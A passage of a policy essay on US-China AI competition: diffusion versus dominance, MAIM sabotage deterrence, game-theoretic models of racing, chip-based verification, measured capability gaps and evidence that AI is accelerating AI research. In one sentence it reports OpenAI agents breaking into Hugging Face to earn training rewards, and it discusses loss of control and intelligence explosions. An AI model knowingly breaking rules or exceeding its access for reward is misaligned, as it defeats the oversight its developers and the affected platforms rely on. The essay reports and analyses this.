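### China's bet on adoption

China's AI policy resembles this view in practice. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets without the world's best model.

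Chinese developers have also worked hard to make AI cheap to run, partly because export controls leave them short of chips. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes.

China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's new installations, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI. But China's factories already have the technicians and suppliers that smarter robots would require, and Ding's account of machine tools suggests that such groundwork is valuable.

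Ding himself has argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. A government can also set a target for adoption without giving small firms any profitable use for AI. So China's strategy can fail even if the theory behind it is correct.

The armed forces face the same problem. Paul Scharre, an American expert on military AI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" more than an arms race. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks the contest is over which military's organisational culture can make good use of the technology.

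### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is a precedent for a sudden lead in a decisive weapon. The United States tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites this four-year gap to argue that competitors "can and will replicate" AGI. The monopoly ended sooner than American intelligence had expected, as the CIA still thought in the summer of 1949 that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

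The United States gained only limited control over other countries from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States and its allies responded with an airlift. The United States held back partly because it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe. American leaders also didn't want another world war. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons, so he doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a country win everyday disputes.

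The dominance view is consistent with much of this history. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet advance into Western Europe, though we can't know whether one would otherwise have happened. The United States also chose not to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, whereas the leader Bostrom describes disables its rivals while it can. A four-year lead might be long enough if AI made technology advance ten times faster. Finally, atomic bombs do not help to design better bombs, so the American lead in 1945 did not tend to widen by itself, whereas a lead in AI might.

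### Weapons that are hard to copy

The Soviet bomb may be a poor guide to how quickly rivals can copy modern technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. They compare imperial Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship that made older ones obsolete, with China's efforts to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had comparable ships in service about three years after Dreadnought's launch in 1906. China has had far more trouble, despite its access to foreign technology and its cyber-espionage.

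Gilli and Gilli argue that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of the teams that designed, tested and repaired the aircraft, so a thief can't get it from blueprints. A stealth fighter also needs specialised industries, whereas Germany already had most of the industrial skills it needed to build its battleships.

AI models are more like the battleship, because anyone who copies a finished model's file has the whole model. The most advanced chips are more like the F-22 stealth fighter, because very few companies have the machines and experience to make them. This fits the current competition, in which China is some months behind in models and much further behind in chips.

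For a lead to fade, knowledge must cross borders quickly but spread slowly within each economy, so that the first country can't profit much before others catch up. Both can happen, because a few hundred specialists may be enough to reproduce a model, while millions of people have to change how they work before an economy benefits much from it. But where the knowledge is as hard to transfer as Gilli and Gilli found, slow diffusion would protect the leader.

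### AI that could install itself

Unlike electricity and machine tools, AI might be able to teach people how to use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that sufficiently capable AI could adapt to the organisation that uses it, solve the problems that hold up its own deployment, and learn on the job. A company might then take it on much as it takes on a new employee, without first redesigning its work. If so, the decades that electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related objection that even if AI's early effects are gradual, this doesn't show that its later effects will be.

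AI adoption has been fast so far. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and the internet took around five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two. This is partly because people can use AI by typing or speaking, and because it runs on computers and networks they already had, which took longer to spread. AI would lose that advantage wherever it needed new equipment, such as robots or power lines.

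The economic evidence is ambiguous. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported no effects of AI on the economy as a whole. That could mean that integration is slow, or it could be the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend heavily on reorganising before they see the gains. Some delays also don't depend on how well the AI performs. Even a flawless application for a new medical device has to wait for the regulator, and a court has to decide who pays when the device harms someone.

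If AI could do the engineering work needed to adopt it, followers would benefit as well as the leader. Britain had too few mechanical engineers to keep up with the United States, but a country that could rent AI engineers might have no such shortage. Ding's skill infrastructure would then matter less, and access to the AI and the chips that run it would matter more. A leader that sold its best systems to everyone would help its rivals catch up, while one that kept them for itself would have both better technology and a faster way to adopt it.

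The more serious challenge to the diffusion view comes from the use of AI in AI research. AI could be a general-purpose technology that also makes research more productive, as the compound microscope did. An AI company can use AI in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or small manufacturers to change. Its staff understand the technology better than almost anyone and can decide for themselves to use it. Its lead could therefore compound while the rest of the economy is still learning to use last year's models.

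Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that outside bottlenecks also limit how fast anyone can build more powerful AI. A company that took the lead in the laboratory would still need customers, factories or an army to turn that lead into power. Cyberattacks are the main exception. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwar, because it takes place entirely on computers and has none of the logistics of physical war. An attacker with a large enough lead in hacking could do serious damage before its own economy had changed much.

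## The case that rivals would act before anyone could win

A country that is falling behind in AI can steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or go to war while it still has a chance of winning. The more governments believe that the leader will come to dominate the others, the more reason they have to stop it, so this belief may make dominance less likely.

### Why a lead could provoke an attack

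A weaker state usually prefers a bad deal to a war, since war is destructive and the state's position may improve later. It has more reason to fight if it expects to fall behind permanently, because the leader could break any deal once nobody was strong enough to enforce it, and every month of waiting would make an attack less likely to succeed. Political scientists call a war that starts for this reason a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a standard result in the field that a large enough shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know each other's strength and aims.

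Rivals may act if they fear that the leader is close to a decisive strategic advantage, even if it is nowhere near one. They may also hold a government responsible for what its companies build. Patell and Guest point to research on Chinese military writers, who treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Rivals have another reason to intervene if they think the leader could lose control of its AI. A loss of control would threaten the leader's allies as well as its enemies, and the leader could not remove that danger by promising to behave well.

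### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try.

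The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and adds that the threat works even if the victim can't tell who carried out the sabotage.

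Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly hostile actions. A state would start with espionage to learn how far its rival had got. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for example by having insiders or hackers spoil a model's training. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, and physical attacks on data centres would be near the top. Each step would show how seriously the state took the threat and give its rival a chance to stop.

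Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company needs for the race. MAIM also requires both sides to remain somewhat vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They would rather states discussed the escalation ladder in advance and let one another inspect their data centres.

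### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide to sabotage the rival's project. Critics including Jason Ross Arnold and a RAND group led by Iskander Rehman warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, or that a sudden advance could catch everyone by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has publicly threatened to attack on a certain signal may find it harder to wait when the signal is ambiguous.

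Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. They also say red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

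The comparison is weaker than it looks because outsiders can't easily tell when a laboratory's human researchers stop mattering, whereas everyone can see when a power grid goes down. AI companies are handing research over to their models gradually, so there may be no single day on which a rival could say this had happened.

Sabotage also works best against a few large targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI improves partly through better algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any one site. As these improve and developers learn to train models across many sites, a project may no longer need a giant data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow progress at the frontier for a while and then stop working. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for little more than that, since they want MAIM to give states some years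 to set up a more stable system of inspection and enforcement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a more serious worry about those years. AI might make the leading projects very hard to hack, for example by finding and fixing bugs in their software. States would then have only the most aggressive ways to stop a rival's project. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a secret model in a particular data centre might fire missiles at the building, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

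Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage is severe enough to deter anyone. A state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose less alarming research methods to avoid an attack. If it went ahead regardless, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to send warnings, but it weakens the claim that MAIM would prevent the race. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

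### When racing is the best choice

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to examine when two countries would race to AGI. In their model, each country decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or to develop AGI more carefully. Exactly one country develops it first and receives a benefit *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit *B* from using the technology later.

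If both countries race or both are careful, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

The table gives one country's expected payoff. The formulas are RAND's, but the values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25 are only illustrative.

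| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Careful | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7 | 4 |
| Careful | Races | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 2 |

When the cost is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although both would get 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left side, which equals 2 in the example, is what a country gains by racing against a careful rival, before counting the danger.

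When the cost is 4, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful (6 rather than 4), but it still does better to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0). If both are careful or both race, neither can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Two countries that would both prefer to be careful could still end up racing because each expects the other to.

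In this model, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, however great the danger. That result assumes the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, which is questionable and which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the second racer added more than 2 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival.

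Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Each can then threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can keep both careful if they think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and if both do better in the meantime by being careful than by racing. Where the prize outweighs the danger, cooperation gets harder as AGI comes closer. The threat also works only if each country can detect cheating.

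The model leaves out sabotage, but it could be added as a change in each country's chance of being first. Suppose the threat of sabotage raised the careful country's chance from 25% to 40%. The gain from racing alone would fall from 2 to 0.8, and even a danger of 1 would then be enough to make mutual caution stable. This assumes that sabotage doesn't start a war, which is what its critics fear most.

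### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the United States and China are in a coordination game but mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. They then change three of the four payoffs.

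They lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because it is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even if researchers learned to align AI, a small group could misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, or competitive pressure could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and a race would leave less of it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because developers who fear falling behind may not stop when a model fails one.

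They lower racing alone to 3, because the winner might not dominate anyone. A lead of one generation of AI may not be enough to dominate, and a country that needed a lead of many generations would have to protect its models from foreign spies for a long time. In 2025 no leading AI company could reliably protect its models from a top intelligence service. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough lead, but would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

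Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and make war less likely. That payoff is now higher than the one for racing alone, as in the last column of RAND's table. These numbers are judgements, however, and someone who thinks the winner would probably dominate and the dangers are modest can restore the original ones and get the prisoner's dilemma again.

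Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think nobody can be that certain, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about China's intentions.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They add that the United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China. But public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and China's priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that reaching superintelligence first would bring dominance.

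The "triple risk" in Rendall and colleagues' title is that the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They cite the possibility of losing as a reason not to provoke a competitor that may not be racing yet, whereas supporters of racing usually cite it as a reason to go faster. On loss of control, they point to the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training or tests.

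They are less sure than Hendrycks and Khoja that rivals would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it seems unlikely that China or the United States would bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless. America's decision not to attack the Soviet bomb programme somewhat supports these doubts. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

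Rendall and colleagues still think war is possible. The United States risked war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could seem at least as threatening. Fear that AI could disarm a nuclear power, justified or not, might make leaders quick to strike in a crisis. Governments can't measure an AI system's military value as easily as they can count missiles and planes, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. An AI race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

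They recommend that countries share methods for making AI safe even if they agree on nothing else, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Why a leader's promises are hard to believe

If rivals would attack out of fear, the leader could try to reassure them. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use AI to threaten their survival as states. They give two reasons rivals would doubt the promise.

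The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may not restrain it once it is far more powerful. Other states normally punish a broken promise by refusing to trade or cooperate later, but a dominant country might no longer need them. American voters might not punish their government either, especially if breaking the promise seemed to benefit the United States.

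Patell and Guest call the other reason the type shift problem. The people who make the promise may leave office, or they may change their minds when domination becomes possible. So a rival could have good reason to worry even if it believed the current president was sincere.

In their mathematical model, a rival that is sure an aggressive leader will gain a decisive advantage has to decide whether to attack first. The leader's promise not to dominate is believable only if the penalty for breaking it, *m*, is at least as large as *V*, the value of domination to an aggressive leader. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help, because an aggressive leader would gladly spend the same amount to avoid a war, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful leader from being left alone.

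Patell and Guest suggest several ways to raise the cost of breaking the promise:

- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over sooner.
- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.
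- Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that switch off when they enter another country's territory. Rivals would have to be confident that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons as well.

Patell and Guest admit that the last two ideas are far outside normal policy. Even the chips held abroad might not restrain a country powerful enough to seize them or rich enough to replace them.

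Promises are more useful when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that AI can give anyone such dominance, an even chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and an even chance that it would then use it against others. The chance of all three is one in eight. If the rival thought that outcome four times as bad as a preventive war, it would attack only if the risk were above one in four, so it would wait.

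If the United States were clearly about to achieve dominance, the first two doubts would disappear and the risk would rise to one in two. To prevent an attack, the promise would have to halve the rival's estimate of American aggression, just when the rival had the most reason to distrust it.

### Assurances built into chips

Technical limits might be more believable than promises, because they don't depend on the leader's goodwill. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and restrict how it could be used in future. Two countries could use such chips to check that both were keeping to an agreed limit on training.

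Each country would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so China would be unlikely to accept an American design without close inspection. One solution is for each device to contain two security processors, one made by each side, and to lock itself if they disagree.

Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but just under a 10% chance if there were only 100. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, so random testing is much better at catching a large secret training project than at preventing theft. They would add factory cameras, a register of chips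 and data centres, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The register would also have to cover the powerful AI chips that countries already own, which have no such processor.

Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take "several years" to develop. They also point out that restricting an AI system's most threatening abilities may not be enough, because ordinary scientific research can lead to new weapons. Once a country has those weapons, limits on its chips no longer protect anyone from them. The two sides would need to install the hardware while they were still so evenly matched that neither could refuse.

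## How long a lead in AI capability lasts

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, American companies have built every frontier model since at least 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### The gap in 2026

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

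Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this measure suggests that China was at most about four months behind, half of CAISI's figure.

Other analysts express the gap in performance between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Within two months, one report had the gap at a record low and another had China at risk of falling further behind. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

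### What "months behind" means

To measure how far a follower is behind the leader, researchers give every model a score. They then count the months between the leader's first release of a model as good as the follower's latest and the release of that latest model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI calculated its scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving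 a given task are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The size of a measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them unpublished. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A percentage gap can therefore shrink just because both models answer nearly every question correctly.

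Each side has a reason to favour its own result. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any scores, which makes its result more credible. But it weighted five fields equally, and one of them, abstract reasoning, rested on a single test where DeepSeek did badly.

The same thing happened in July with Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The British and American testing institutes then tried it on hacking tasks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models.

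The measured lag also depends on when companies release their models. It drops whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows until the next one. Outsiders mostly test public models, while the leading companies have better ones in-house, so if an American company delays a release, its lead appears to shrink even though its best model is as far ahead as before.

### The gap in computing power

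The American lead in hardware is much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

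China has plenty of electricity but makes too few good chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projects that the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

Epoch AI traces the shortage mainly to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use, a ratio that Epoch AI expects to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. By this estimate, Huawei's share is smaller than the Council on Foreign Relations estimates, but it is rising slowly instead of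 falling. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would roughly match Nvidia's supply, but its weaker processors would still limit its output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies use Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American export policy may therefore affect the hardware gap over the next few years more than Huawei does.

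Chinese chips are more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). For training, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. That may be starting to change. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

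A country short of chips can be only months behind in models because a follower needs less computing power than the leader did. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and the follower skips many of the leader's failed experiments. If the computing power needed for a given score falls threefold a year, a company eight months behind needs only about half as much as the leader used. A shortage of chips does more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

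### How followers catch up

Rivals can learn some of what the leader knows without doing the research themselves. OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of how R1 was trained. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can see from its models what is possible. Researchers also change jobs and take their experience with them, including knowledge that was never written down.

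Companies think such knowledge is valuable to rivals. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

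Stealing a model's parameters would close the gap at once, but only temporarily, because the thief would still need the people and chips to build the next model. Smuggling foreign chips or renting them would help with the chips, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing both.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed method. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United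 States in July.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, which seems more plausible. Chinese models contain innovations of their own, and DeepSeek's low running costs come largely from its models' design, which an American model's answers would not reveal. But distillation could explain part of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's, since a model trained on another's answers may do best on familiar kinds of questions.

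American companies are now trying to block distillation, and Ahmed lists both this crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the official is right, the gap should widen as the crackdown takes effect. But several other things are changing at the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't prove that distillation was the main reason the gap had been narrow.

Distillation and theft can keep a follower close behind the leader. But a follower can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so it needs ideas of its own to overtake the leader.

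### How fast AI is improving

The dominance argument expects leads to grow once AI does the work of improving AI. The first sign would be faster progress.

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster.

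*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete. When it was published in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks. At the earlier pace, horizons would have reached only about seven hours by then.

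Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so some early progress was easier than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the same problem doesn't account for the recent gains.

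A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google released on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

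METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to investigate is a large part of research, so people may still have to do an important part of the job.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

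The best evidence comes from METR's study of a single company, Anthropic, which took eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, chips and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

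METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

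The published case is weaker than the one METR saw because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its confidential report estimated that the speedup was just under a factor of two and said the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

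Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI helped software developers, its sample was missing many of the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most. METR therefore thinks it underestimated how much AI helped.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for AI to double the overall pace of AI progress, it would have to make researchers about ten times as productive. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so researchers would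 have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks this could compound very quickly. Tom Davidson, who also studies the feedback loop, is more cautious. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) breaks the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more work produces more research progress, and more progress produces better AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is still uncertain about the second. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would keep AI from helping much, but a shortage could still limit AI's contribution later. So he now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but is only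 moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't by itself mean a longer lead, because followers may be speeding up too. Suppose a follower starts eight months behind and the leader then doubles its pace for a year. The table shows three possibilities.

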